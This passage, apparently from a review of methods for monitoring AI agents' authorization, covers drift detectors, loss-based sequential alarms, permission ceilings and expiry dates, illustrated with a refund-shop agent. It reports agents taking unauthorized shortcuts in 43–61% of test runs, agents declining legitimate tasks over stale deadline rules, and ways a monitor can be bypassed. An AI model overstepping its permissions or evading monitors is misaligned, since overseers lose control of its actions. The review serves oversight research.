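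In the other two scenarios, the baseline ended higher than the deviation score. Fernandez notes that the baseline had fallen from an earlier peak (0.388 to 0.270 in the tool-mix scenario) as drifted behaviour entered the history it used for comparison. That is a weakness, but the two scores are not directly comparable, because the baseline is a Jensen–Shannon divergence alone and the deviation score gives that divergence a weight of 0.40. A fair comparison would set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate and see which alarm came first. Fernandez reports neither false-alarm rates nor alarm times for the baseline.

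Two further tests used real agent software. In n8n, a tool for automating workflows, the alarm came 9 steps after an abrupt change, at a threshold of 0.30. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, it came after an average of 126 steps across six runs with gradual drift. In the LangGraph runs, a script chose the tools in place of a language model, so those results don't show how a language model drifts.

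### Does a change in behaviour come before the harm?

An early alarm is useful only if behaviour shifts before harm occurs. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, simulates such a case. Its monitor compares the current mix of decisions with an expected mix, again by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The simulated agents chose among eight types of action, one of them prohibited. In each drifting episode, the researchers changed the mix of the seven permitted types for 70 steps, then made the prohibited type more likely. They counted a violation once the prohibited type passed 10% of decisions.

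The behaviour monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that tracked only the frequency of the prohibited action. Both monitors used 400 decisions per step, raised alarms in at most 5% of the episodes without drift, and eventually separated episodes with drift from those without it perfectly.

Most of the 65 steps come from the 70-step harmless phase at the start of the drift. The paper states that the drift was constructed this way and that the result does not show general superiority. The 5% also leaves out alarms on benign shifts, because the clean episodes contained no drift. An agent that swapped one acceptable routine for another would set off the same early alarm.

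In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) ran a real language model, Claude Sonnet, on 40 simulated office tasks. Their monitor forecasts violations within a task rather than looking for changes from past behaviour. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules use this information to assign one of five risk levels, from "safe" through "mild" to "violated". The forecast comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next level depends only on the current one. If P is the table of one-step probabilities, the entries of P^h give the chance of being at each level after h steps. Because no run leaves "violated", the entry for that level is the chance of a violation within h steps. From "mild", the chance of a violation is 13% on the next step and 46% within five.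 The five-step chance is 85% in communication tasks and below 5% in technical ones.

In 72 test runs, the monitor flagged 36 of the 38 runs with violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). A language model that judged each step separately flagged 52.6% of the runs with violations and 38.2% of the safe runs.

The type of task may account for nearly all of this. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs and only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before its first step would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor has access to the type of task, but they do not test it against this simpler rule. Their labels are also coarse, because an irreversible network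 action, such as sending an email, counts as a violation once the agent has read sensitive data, even if the agent removed everything sensitive from the message.

The rest of the evidence also depends heavily on drift that researchers created. *Recursive Governance* (2026) reports a simulation in which a monitor flagged all seven agents with injected drift and none of the ten healthy ones. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) found that drift began after a median of 73 interactions, but both the workflows and their drift were simulated. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite this figure as observed data when they argue that agents without adaptive oversight cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

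Agents sometimes exceed their authorization without being told to. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. The most capable models tested overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, even though no attacker was involved. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agents, these figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work. In the paper's title, "drift" means an outright violation during a task, whereas in this report it means a change over time.

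Two findings by Cao and colleagues point to problems for behaviour monitors. The most common fault, reading more data than the task needs, was concentrated in the first half of a run, which leaves little time for a warning. The rate of overstepping also hardly varied when the same model repeated the tasks. If an agent oversteps from its first day, the reference period will include that overstepping, and a monitor that looks for departures from the period will treat it as normal. The principal may have approved the written grant without approving the agent's behaviour during that period.

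Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors trained only on healthy runs of real agents. The monitors detected many of the failures Dubey injected, such as endless loops, but on a small set of failures that arose naturally, they did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones.

### A fixed or a sliding reference period

All these monitors need a reference period. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, lists the options. A fixed reference stays the same until someone resets it, a growing one keeps its starting point and adds new data, and a sliding one keeps its length and moves forward. A model trained on the data can also replace the data as the reference. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses the two main types, sliding and fixed, on different data sets. The sliding version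 compares each window of data with the one just before it, and the fixed version compares each new batch with data from before the drift.

A monitor that compares an agent's recent behaviour with the period just before it can miss slow drift. In Fernandez's tool-mix scenario, the intended share of safe tools fell from 75% to 15% over 250 steps, or 0.24 percentage points per step. Two neighbouring windows of 30 steps therefore differ by about 7 points on average. Chance alone gives that difference a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the drift would rarely stand out. Against a fixed reference of 50 steps, the gap reaches 30 points halfway through the drift, nearly three standard deviations for that comparison. Longer windows help a sliding monitor, but a slow enough drift can still go undetected at any window length.

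A fixed reference has the opposite fault, because it goes stale. If the shop records its agent's behaviour in May, winter boots will set off an alarm in November, and may do so every year. A reference taken from the same month of the previous year would avoid that, if the agent has been running that long. Approved changes to the agent can also make a reference stale. When Dubey moved a monitor from one language model to another without retraining it, it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs and distinguished failures no better than chance. It worked well again after being retrained on healthy runs of the new model. An alarm is therefore reasonable if the shop's supplier swaps the model, since the agent has changed, but it is little indication of whether the new model is worse.

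The baseline also has to cover enough interactions. Rath uses an agent's first 20. If the agent used a tool in half of them, the baseline alone gives that share a standard error of about 11 percentage points, before any new interactions are measured.

A fixed reference is the better starting point for checking whether a grant still fits, because it dates from when the principal gave the grant. A sliding reference can run beside it to catch abrupt changes. Someone has to decide when to reset the fixed reference, and resetting it amounts to approving the agent's current behaviour. If the shop adopts last month's behaviour as the new normal without checking it, the new standard may include a fault, so staff should first audit a sample from that month. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend keeping the old reference available for audit after an update.

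### An unchanged agent in a changed world

The main objection to behaviour monitors is that they measure only departures from how the agent behaved under the original grant. Even with a perfect reference, they raise no alarm if the world changes but the agent's behaviour doesn't. For example, the refund agent pays on the fraudsters' forged photographs just as it paid on genuine ones in May.

Written out, the monitor's data are the overall frequencies of the agent's actions:

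P(action) = sum over all cases of P(action | case) × P(case).

The first factor describes the agent and the second describes the cases it meets. The formula does not include the right verdict for a case, which is P(Y|X) in the notation for concept drift. If the forgeries replace honest claims one for one, the frequencies stay the same while the losses rise. By Song's theorem, no test based on those frequencies can detect the change.

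The monitor can even favour the wrong response. It would raise an alarm if an agent became suspicious and began to ask for a second photograph, because this departs from the agent's reference behaviour, but not if the agent kept paying.

The formula also shows that a change in either the agent or its surroundings can cause an alarm. If more customers complain about broken goods, the agent will examine more photographs even though it handles each complaint as before. One way to find out which changed is to compare the agent's behaviour in similar situations. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* proposes a separate baseline for each class of situation, which takes account of what the agent has accumulated in memory. The shop could also give the agent the same set of test requests every week. Because the requests stay the same, any lasting change in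 the answers would come from the agent, its memory or its tools.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that they can watch more than the agent. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of work on validating agents, finds that researchers repeatedly propose monitoring the agent's memory and the material it retrieves, the versions and data formats of its tools, and the environment or workload. Marín and Chaudhary likewise distinguish drift in behaviour from what they call calibration decay, in which settings chosen for an environment stop suiting it as it changes. But their software compares transaction outcomes and tool calls with a reference, so it detects a change in the environment only if that change affects the outcomes or the calls.

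This reply has merit, but following it takes the principal a lot of work. The shop has to work out which facts its $100 limit depended on, such as how often carriers break parcels, how hard it is to fake a photograph and what an ordinary order costs. Some of the data belong to other firms, and the shop needs a reference period for each series. Monitoring more series also produces more false alarms, as monitoring more agents does. With twenty independent detectors, raising each threshold by ln 20, or about 3, roughly restores the false-alarm rate of a single detector, but makes every detector somewhat slower to detect a change.

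Even then, monitoring the surroundings detects only changes that show up in the data the shop collects, such as a surge in broken-vase claims. A steady trickle of convincing forged photographs would change the right verdict without visibly changing the requests. The shop would learn of the forgeries only from other evidence, for example if an auditor asked a customer to send back the broken pieces.

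## The case for alarms tied to losses

An auditor who asks for the pieces of the broken vase and never receives them learns that the refund was wrong and the shop lost money on it, which the agent's log doesn't show. Some statisticians would base the whole monitor on such findings. They argue that most changes in the customers, the goods or the agent's habits do no harm, so a monitor should ignore them and raise an alarm only on evidence that the average loss has risen by more than the principal will accept.

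*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) sets out a method that later researchers have extended. One of its experiments illustrates that the look of the data is a poor predictor of harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, moved off-centre or covered with zigzag lines. Moving a digit is arguably the mildest of these changes to a person's eye, but it was the only one that consistently raised the network's error rate by more than their tolerance of ten percentage points.

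### From a tolerance to an alarm

To use the method, the shop first chooses a loss for each audited refund, say 1 if the refund was wrong and 0 if it was right. The expected loss, which statisticians call the risk, is then the error rate. Dollars lost would also work as the loss, because the method only needs the loss to have a fixed maximum. Next the owners choose a tolerance, say a rise in the error rate of five percentage points, from 5% to 10%.

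The shop knows neither the original error rate nor the current one exactly. If the 5% came from 50 wrong refunds among 1,000 audited, the true rate might have been somewhat higher. A standard calculation gives an upper bound, U, of 6.5%, with a 2.5% chance that the true rate was above it. For the current rate the monitor computes a lower bound, L, after each new audit. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerance,

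which here means when L passes 11.5%. At that point even a cautious estimate of today's error rate exceeds a generous estimate of the old one by more than the owners allowed.

L has to be valid at every moment because the shop will check it after every audit. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, the error rate of an ordinary bound stayed within its 10% allowance when they checked the bound once, but soon exceeded 10% when they checked it continually.

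Bets can provide a bound that stays valid under constant checking, as in the e-detectors of Shin and colleagues. To test the rate of 11.5%, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets at each audit that errors are more common than that. If the gambler expects a rate of 25%, each wrong refund multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.115, about 2.17, and each right one multiplies it by 0.75/0.885, about 0.85. If the true rate is 11.5% or less, the chance that the stake ever reaches $40 is at most 2.5%. When it reaches $40, the shop can rule out 11.5% and every lower rate. L is the lowest rate that bets of this kind have not yet ruled out.

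With the forged photographs in circulation, 20 audits contain on average 5 wrong refunds and 15 right ones, which together multiply the stake by about four. A gambler who starts on the day the fraud begins therefore needs about 53 audits to trigger the alarm. As long as the error rate never passes 10%, each of the two bounds adds at most 2.5% to the chance of a false alarm, so the chance of even one over the agent's whole life is at most 5%.

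But fraud rarely begins on the agent's first day. When the error rate may vary over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas track its average since monitoring began, so a good early record keeps that average low even after the error rate rises. After 1,000 audits at a 5% error rate, it takes about 480 more at 25% for the average to pass 11.5%, even before any allowance for chance. To address this, they start a new test at every audit and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a lower bound on the average run length (ARL).

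At an ARL of 160,000, the approximate formula gives a delay of 171 audits for the loss-based test, compared with 53 for a CUSUM detector tuned to a rise in the error rate from 5% to 25%. The loss-based test takes longer because it offers a stronger guarantee, keeping its ARL at every error rate up to the tolerance. The CUSUM detector's ARL applies only while the error rate stays at 5%, and it would raise alarms far more often at 10%, which the owners tolerate.

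A small audit at the start makes the test much slower. If the staff had checked only 100 refunds and found 5 wrong, U would be 11.3% and the alarm line 16.3%, and the same formula would give about 490 audits. A principal who plans to monitor losses should audit many cases when making the grant, because nobody can measure the original error rate more precisely later if the cases have changed.

### Today's loss and the average so far

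Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the expected loss at each moment instead of its running average. The shop sets a limit, ε, and after each audit multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(z − ε),

where z is the loss on that refund and λ is the size of the bet. The alarm comes when the stake reaches 1/δ, and δ is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. With ε at 11.5% and λ at about 1.33, the formula gives the same multipliers as before, 2.17 and 0.85. The guarantee requires only that the loss is bounded and that λ depends on past audits alone. The cases may change suddenly or gradually, and one refund may influence the next.

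Timans and colleagues set the size of the bet, λ, from the average and variance of past losses, and bet nothing while the average is below ε. This protects the stake during a long good spell. But if the average covers the whole record, the rule has the same fault as the running average, and after 1,000 good audits the shop would wait about 480 more before its first serious bet. With an average over the last 50 audits, it would wait about 16. They recommend such windows for faster detection, but warn that short ones raise the chance of false alarms.

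The experiments tested the method on images with a growing share of outliers, satellite photographs of land use from several years, and data from a decaying naval turbine. It had the shortest detection delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. A running average of the losses, with no allowance for random variation, often raised alarms too early.

The method assumes that a label follows every decision, but a shop that audits only a random sample of refunds can still apply it to that sample. The guarantee also does not cover future decisions. An agent that passes today's test may exceed the limit tomorrow, because the method allows the data to change in any way.

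### Telling mild shifts from severe ones

An alarm about losses doesn't show the shop what went wrong. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, try to diagnose the cause while ignoring mild input shifts. For each new prediction error, their monitor records what share of the errors on a set of reference cases are larger. If nothing has changed, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a gambler can't expect to profit by betting on it, and growth in the gambler's stake is evidence of change.

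When the mix of cases shifts, WATCH reweights the reference set to match the new mix. If boots made up 10% of the shop's requests in the reference period and 30% in November, each boot request in the reference set counts three times. The gambler then profits only if errors on boot requests have changed or the reweighting is inaccurate, as it could be if the reference period had contained hardly any boot requests. A second monitor tracks only the inputs. If both monitors raise alarms, Prinster and colleagues diagnose an input shift too severe to adjust for. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, they diagnose concept drift.

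In a test on medical spending data, they changed the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The prediction ranges went on containing the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. A standard monitor of the same family raised an alarm anyway, and WATCH did not. For harmful concept drift they compared its speed with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on three data sets:

| False-alarm limit | Average delay, WATCH | Average delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas |
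|---|---:|---:|
| At most a 1% chance of ever raising one | 116–190 cases | 537–803 cases |
| ARL of 20,000 | 102–156 cases | 111–193 cases |

Most of WATCH's advantage disappears under the second criterion, and the two methods tied on one data set. The comparison also set the tolerance to zero. WATCH has no tolerance setting, and its gambler can bet on smaller errors as well as larger ones, so concept drift that *improved* the predictions might also trigger an alarm. WATCH therefore tests for something slightly different from losses passing a limit.

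WATCH doesn't save on labels either, since it needs one for each case it tests. The forged photographs cause both an input shift and concept drift, which would probably confuse its diagnosis. With both alarms on, the shop would read "severe input shift" and might overlook the concept drift.

### Estimating errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing verdicts with a second model's estimates of how wrong the first model is. The shop's staff would train the second model on audited refunds, from which it might learn that refunds to new customers with no tracking record are often wrong. It could then score every refund immediately.

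Such a model usually estimates the size of an error poorly, so Amoukou and colleagues use it only to separate large errors from small ones. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff above which few of the cases are false discoveries, meaning cases whose true error was low. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases above the cutoff and subtracts the share of false discoveries measured on the labelled data. It compares the result with the original rate of large errors, with margins for chance as in the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas.

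Across thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, this monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the second model's estimates instead detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The cutoff method performed this well even though the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors. However, Amoukou and colleagues defined harmful shifts separately for each method, as those that made the method raise an alarm when it was given the true errors. This definition produced about 3,000 harmful shifts for the cutoff method and about 1,200 for the averaging method, so the two detection rates were measured on different sets of shifts.

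In a test on US census data, models were trained in one state and applied to the others over five years. The cutoff method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and only 2% of its alarms were false. The averaging method detected 1% of harmful shifts. In this setting, a principal could trust an alarm from the cutoff method, but the absence of one would offer little reassurance because the method missed more than half of the harmful shifts.

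The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false discoveries do not become more common than they were in the labelled data, which nobody can check without labels. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings. But the assumption concerns unnecessary flags, and the forged photographs cause missed ones. In the staff's old audits, a clear picture of a broken vase went with a genuine claim, so the second model gives the forgeries a low score. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, even though the assumption and the guarantee both hold. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) states the general limit that, without labels, a monitor cannot detect a change in the right verdicts if the inputs stay the same.

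*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of testing to AI agents. Another model scores each step of a run, and the method uses labelled earlier runs to decide when the scores justify stopping the agent. On six data sets and three agents, it controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than using the raw scores. On one data set, stopping bad runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

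The method needs few labels. To keep false alarms below 5% of successful runs, with 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs to set the threshold, plus others to train on. But the 5% limit applies to each run separately, so if the shop's agent handled 100 refunds correctly every day, up to five of them could set off false alarms daily. The labelled runs must also resemble the current ones, which is uncertain when a grant may be out of date.

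### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 emerged

In one hospital study, the data changed sharply but measured performance did not. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A classifier looked for 14 findings in each image. The researchers measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it. They also used a drift detector to compare samples of 500 images from different months by their visual features and the classifier's outputs.

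The drift detector flagged both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC stayed nearly level throughout the wave, so anyone who cares only about losses could call these alarms unnecessary.

Kore and colleagues instead recommend monitoring the inputs as well as performance. Their data give several reasons to be cautious about the steady AUROC. It was an average over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, so it could not reveal a failure to recognise the new disease. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists wrote could have distorted the labels.

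They also point out that a fixed audit sample can hide a rise in errors. Suppose the shop's auditors always check 90 domestic refunds and 10 foreign ones, because that was the mix in May. If 5% of the domestic refunds and 20% of the foreign ones are wrong, they measure an error rate of 6.5%. If half the orders later come from abroad, the true rate rises to 12.5%, but the auditors still measure 6.5%. A monitor of the inputs would detect the shift, and the auditors could then change the sample. Such a monitor is worth keeping to trigger more audits, even if the decision to suspend the grant depends only on losses.

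Input monitors also have weaknesses. In the artificial tests, the detector never caught an increase in the share of men from samples of 500 images, even when the increase was 50%. With 4,000 images, it caught the increase only once it reached 40%, and a small clinic may take months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The detector was also much more sensitive to extra patients aged 18 to 35 than to extra patients over 65.

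Later clinical work has also monitored the people who use the system. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial X-ray programs on past images at two NHS trusts in Britain. Besides the images and the programs' outputs, they recorded how often human readers accepted the programs' findings over ten sessions. The acceptance rate did not change at one trust, but at the other it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to their statistical model. Without knowing which findings were correct, they could not tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good program or had stopped checking it.

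The shop faces the same ambiguity if it treats staff approval as a label. An employee who has approved 500 refunds in a row may look less carefully at the next one, and the measured error rate then falls even if the agent is no more accurate. Occasional audits by somebody who can't see the agent's decision would help to show whether the agent is making fewer errors or staff are missing more of them. Luis and colleagues also lost the second trust's records of images and outputs before they could analyse them, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days.

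### Late verdicts and missing outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for labels that arrive late or in batches, and their limit on false alarms still holds. But the alarm is delayed by at least as long as the labels are. Suppose the shop pays 100 refunds a day and audits all of them, but can settle each case only after 30 days, when the return period ends. About 3,000 refunds then go out before the first verdict on a forged photograph. If the error rate is 20 percentage points higher than before, about 600 extra refunds are wrong, at a cost of up to $60,000. The test itself needs 171 audits, which adds about 34 more wrong refunds. Better statistics can reduce only those 34, so this shop would gain more from a quicker check, such as asking for the broken pieces at once.

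A limit that has become too tight poses a different problem, because the missing verdicts never arrive. Timans and colleagues assume that each case leads to a decision, then a label, then a loss. When the grant forbids an action, the sequence stops before the agent acts. Nobody observes what would have happened if the agent had paid a $130 refund, so the average loss covers only the actions that the grant permits:

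measured risk = E[loss | the agent was allowed to act].

If rising prices push most refunds above the agent's $100 limit, the agent handles fewer of them. Its error rate may stay at 5% while its total losses fall, so the monitor's figures improve. The shop should add waiting times and staff costs to the loss, but that would show only that the limit is expensive, not whether the agent could be trusted with a higher one.

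The shop can get evidence on that by having the agent propose a decision on each refund between $100 and $150 while staff continue to make the real one. The bet can then run in reverse, as Timans and colleagues describe, with the stake growing when losses stay *below* the limit. If the agent's proposals are wrong 5% of the time, about 117 proposals should be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is under 11.5%. That conclusion holds only while the cases stay the same, and a higher limit may itself change them by attracting more ambitious fraudsters.

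## The case for stated conditions and expiry dates

When the shop's owners set the $100 limit, they relied on facts they could have written down, such as the version of the agent's model, its 5% error rate and the price of an ordinary order. Some researchers would write such facts into the grant, along with an end date, and suspend the grant as soon as one of the facts stops being true or the date arrives. If the supplier then swaps the model, the agent loses its authority to pay before the new model issues any refunds. The loss-based test needs about 171 audits to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 25%, while a condition on the model version needs only a notice from the supplier. However, somebody has to think of the condition beforehand, and the notice has to arrive.

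### Which changes a grant may survive

Zhang and Zhang propose that a grant should specify a transition envelope and an effect ceiling as well as the agent's initial permissions. The envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive, and the ceiling is the full set of effects that it could ever permit. A change outside the envelope suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if that action is small and well below the ceiling. For example, if the envelope doesn't cover a change of model, switching to a new model would suspend the grant even if it attempted the same refunds as the old one, because the owners never evaluated it.

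Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can move:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling.

The software may narrow the agent's permissions at any time without asking anyone, but it may widen them only on the kind of evidence that the grant specifies in advance. The shop might start the agent's refund limit at $100, set a ceiling of $300, and let the limit rise after 200 audited refunds with few errors. Raising it past $300 would require a new grant from the owners, however good the agent's record. This partly solves the problem of a limit that has become too tight, because the owners decide once how far it may rise.

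Zhang and Zhang sort the changes a monitor should look for into six overlapping classes. The table gives an example of each from the shop and the response they consider typical.

| Class of change | Example in the shop | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier swaps the model | Measure the agent again; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | The agent gains access to bank transfers | Work out its permissions again; narrow them or request a new grant |
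| Delegation | The agent passes foreign complaints to a second agent | Give the second agent only what that subtask needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from proposing refunds to paying them | Use separate permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from a customer's email becomes a rule in the agent's memory | Track where text came from; restrict what the agent stores |
| Enforcement | Somebody switches off the log of payments | Stop until a person with higher authority approves the change |

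The owners choose which of these changes a grant survives, so none ends it automatically. Simple rules work poorly here. A grant that lapsed whenever the agent's stored data changed would end each time the agent saved a note, while one tied only to the agent's list of tools would remain in force even if someone replaced the agent's model or poisoned its memory.

All six classes concern the agent, its task or its safeguards. None covers a change in the customers, so the grant would stay in force despite the forged photographs.

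### What the ceiling guarantees

The paper's main theorem is that every protected effect the agent causes lies within a ceiling that the user issued. The proof is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active permissions ⊆ ceiling.

An action does no more than the monitor checked, the monitor admits only requests within the active permissions, and those permissions never exceed the user's ceiling. The theorem assumes that every protected effect passes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that no helper agent receives more authority than the ceiling allows.

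The first link is the hardest to secure. Suppose an agent has permission to run tests on a local machine, and its software loads a new network service without notifying the monitor. The agent can now send test results to an outside server, but the monitor receives only requests to run a local test and approves them. Zhang and Zhang use this case to prove that, if the monitor's information about the agent is out of date, the number of effects outside the ceiling can grow without limit. The ceiling therefore depends on detecting changes almost as much as the list does.

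Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only what the agent can do, so a refund agent that paid every forged claim under $100 would still satisfy it. It also does not stop leaks, because an agent might read a secret under one permission and send a message under another, with both effects inside the ceiling. Similarly, a permitted software library and a permitted settings change may together open a network connection that neither would open alone. The paper leaves such combined changes as its main unsolved problem.

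If the agent can produce the evidence that widens its permissions, an attacker who controls the agent can raise them to the ceiling. The shop can then rely only on the $300 ceiling, whatever limit is in force. For a tighter guarantee, the shop would have to require something the agent cannot supply, such as an outside audit, a person's signature or the arrival of a date. Permissions also tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence accumulates and nothing lowers them. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any permission that the agent has not used for a set number of steps. They offer no general method for choosing the ceiling.

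### Evidence tied to its assumptions

Conditions can also cover the agent's surroundings. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether the evidence behind a grant is still valid from whether it still applies. The shop's audit from May is still a genuine record in November, but the customers it describes may no longer resemble the current ones. Under this scheme, each piece of evidence comes with the assumptions under which it was collected, and it supports the agent's authority only while those assumptions hold. Evidence that passes both tests supports claims, such as that the agent can trade safely without supervision. The principal's policy turns those claims into permissions, up to a ceiling the principal has declared.

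The agent's authority has a version number that rises by one whenever its permissions expand or shrink. Each approved action carries the number in force when the system approved it. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. A program that treated the queued order as approved would place a trade the agent is no longer allowed to make. A gateway that compares the numbers rejects the order, which then needs fresh approval under version 42. The shop would face the same problem if its agent approved refunds overnight and the bank paid them in the morning, because suspending the grant at dawn would not by itself cancel the refunds already approved.

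That example is hypothetical, but Shajari tested the mechanism in an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. An order approved under version 1 reached the gateway after version 2 had taken effect, and the gateway rejected it without contacting the broker. In another test, the market moved from the conditions of the agent's evaluation to unfamiliar ones, while the agent stayed the same. Its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it lost the right to trade with real money. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its authority under version 3. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the version number unchanged.

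The principal has to choose what should happen when a condition fails, because the failure alone does not settle it. Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence and market change. The cautious policy cut the maximum order to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while the more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000.

These tests show that the software follows its rules in one simulated domain. Shajari designed both the framework and the scenarios, and fed each change directly to the monitor, so the results don't show how often a real change would go unnoticed. An outside broker that ignored the version numbers could also accept an order just before a cut took effect. Because one version number covers all of an agent's permissions, lowering the trading limit also voids pending actions unrelated to it. An attacker could exploit this by deliberately triggering conditions to keep the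 agent from working.

### Dates, budgets and rechecks

An end date is the simplest condition to enforce, since it needs only a clock. Zhang and Zhang use a budget of protected actions, though they note that a grant could have both. The two limits fail in different circumstances. At 100 refunds a day, a 90-day grant and a budget of 9,000 refunds end on the same day. If a fraud ring triples the number of requests, the budget runs out in 30 days, while the 90-day grant allows 27,000 refunds. But a budget never ends a permission that nobody uses, such as the one left over from the shop's failed product launch.

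A grant can also combine an expiry date with other triggers. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record for when one agent accepts the terms of a service that another agent runs. The record expires on a set date or when either the terms or the accepting agent changes. To detect a change in the agent, the software computes a fingerprint from the agent's model, tools and settings. The agent reports this fingerprint itself, and the other side cannot verify it.

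Choosing the date is harder than enforcing it. Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, address a related problem, in which an agent works from recorded facts that can go out of date without notice. They model each fact as switching at random between true and false. If q is the probability that the fact no longer holds, then after a time Δ without any new observation,

q(t + Δ) = q∞ + (q(t) − q∞) e^(−κΔ).

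Here κ is the rate at which the fact stops being true plus the rate at which it becomes true again, and q∞ is the first rate divided by κ. Doubt starts near zero after a check and rises towards q∞, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose the shop relies on forged photographs being rare. If this stops being true after 200 days on average, and becomes true again after another 600 on average, κ is 1/150 per day and q∞ is 75%. The chance that it is false is about 14% thirty days after a check and about 34% after 90 days.

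A check is worth most when its answer could change what the agent does. Wu and colleagues value it at the smaller of two amounts: q times the loss from relying on a false fact, and 1 − q times the loss from abandoning a true one. Suppose that these losses are $4,000 and $1,000 for the shop, and that investigating the photographs costs $500 of staff time. The check then pays for itself once q reaches 12.5%, about 27 days after the last one. Above 50% it no longer pays, because the shop should simply stop relying on the fact. (The full formula also allows for how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer will stay useful.)

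ERRAND, the scheduler built on this formula, was tested in a simulation where the agent had 26 recorded items and 2,000 steps, and could use up to 12 steps in every 100 for checks. The agent succeeded on 71.9% of the relevant steps with ERRAND, compared with 61.9% when it used the same number of steps for checks without weighing the value of each check, and 51.1% when it made no checks. With no cap, ERRAND still used only 11% of its steps for checks.

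A fixed schedule based on published estimates of how long facts last succeeded on 68.3% of steps when those estimates were about right, but on only 46.7% when the world changed at a different pace. ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates of change, because it also learned from what the agent happened to observe while working. The shop's 27-day interval would have the same weakness as the fixed schedule, since it depends on a guess that forgeries become common once in 200 days. An owner who hears of a new fraud should bring the check forward.

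Restrictions can also remain after their reasons no longer apply. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) followed one person's collection of files for six weeks while three AI tools edited it under shared rules. Each repeatable mistake was supposed to lead to a new rule or an automatic check, but nothing removed old rules automatically. The rule text tripled from about 4,900 to 15,100 words, even though the owner cut it by a third along the way.

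Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether the fixes were still necessary by replaying five past mistakes on a newer model, with and without the fix for each. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those it avoided the mistake either way. This is thin evidence for deleting rules. Only one completed task involved removing a written rule, and it was run three times without the rule. An agent that made the mistake half the time would still avoid it in all three runs one time in eight. But the full set of 30 runs took only ten minutes and cost $3.55. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording the model version that prompted each rule and a date for testing it again, which would also suit the shop's $100 limit.

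Dates also need to be kept current. In 7 of the 30 runs, the agent declined the task because the copied files contained deadlines that looked imminent by the computer's real clock, and a rule discouraged optional work near a deadline.

### How much work has to stay under review

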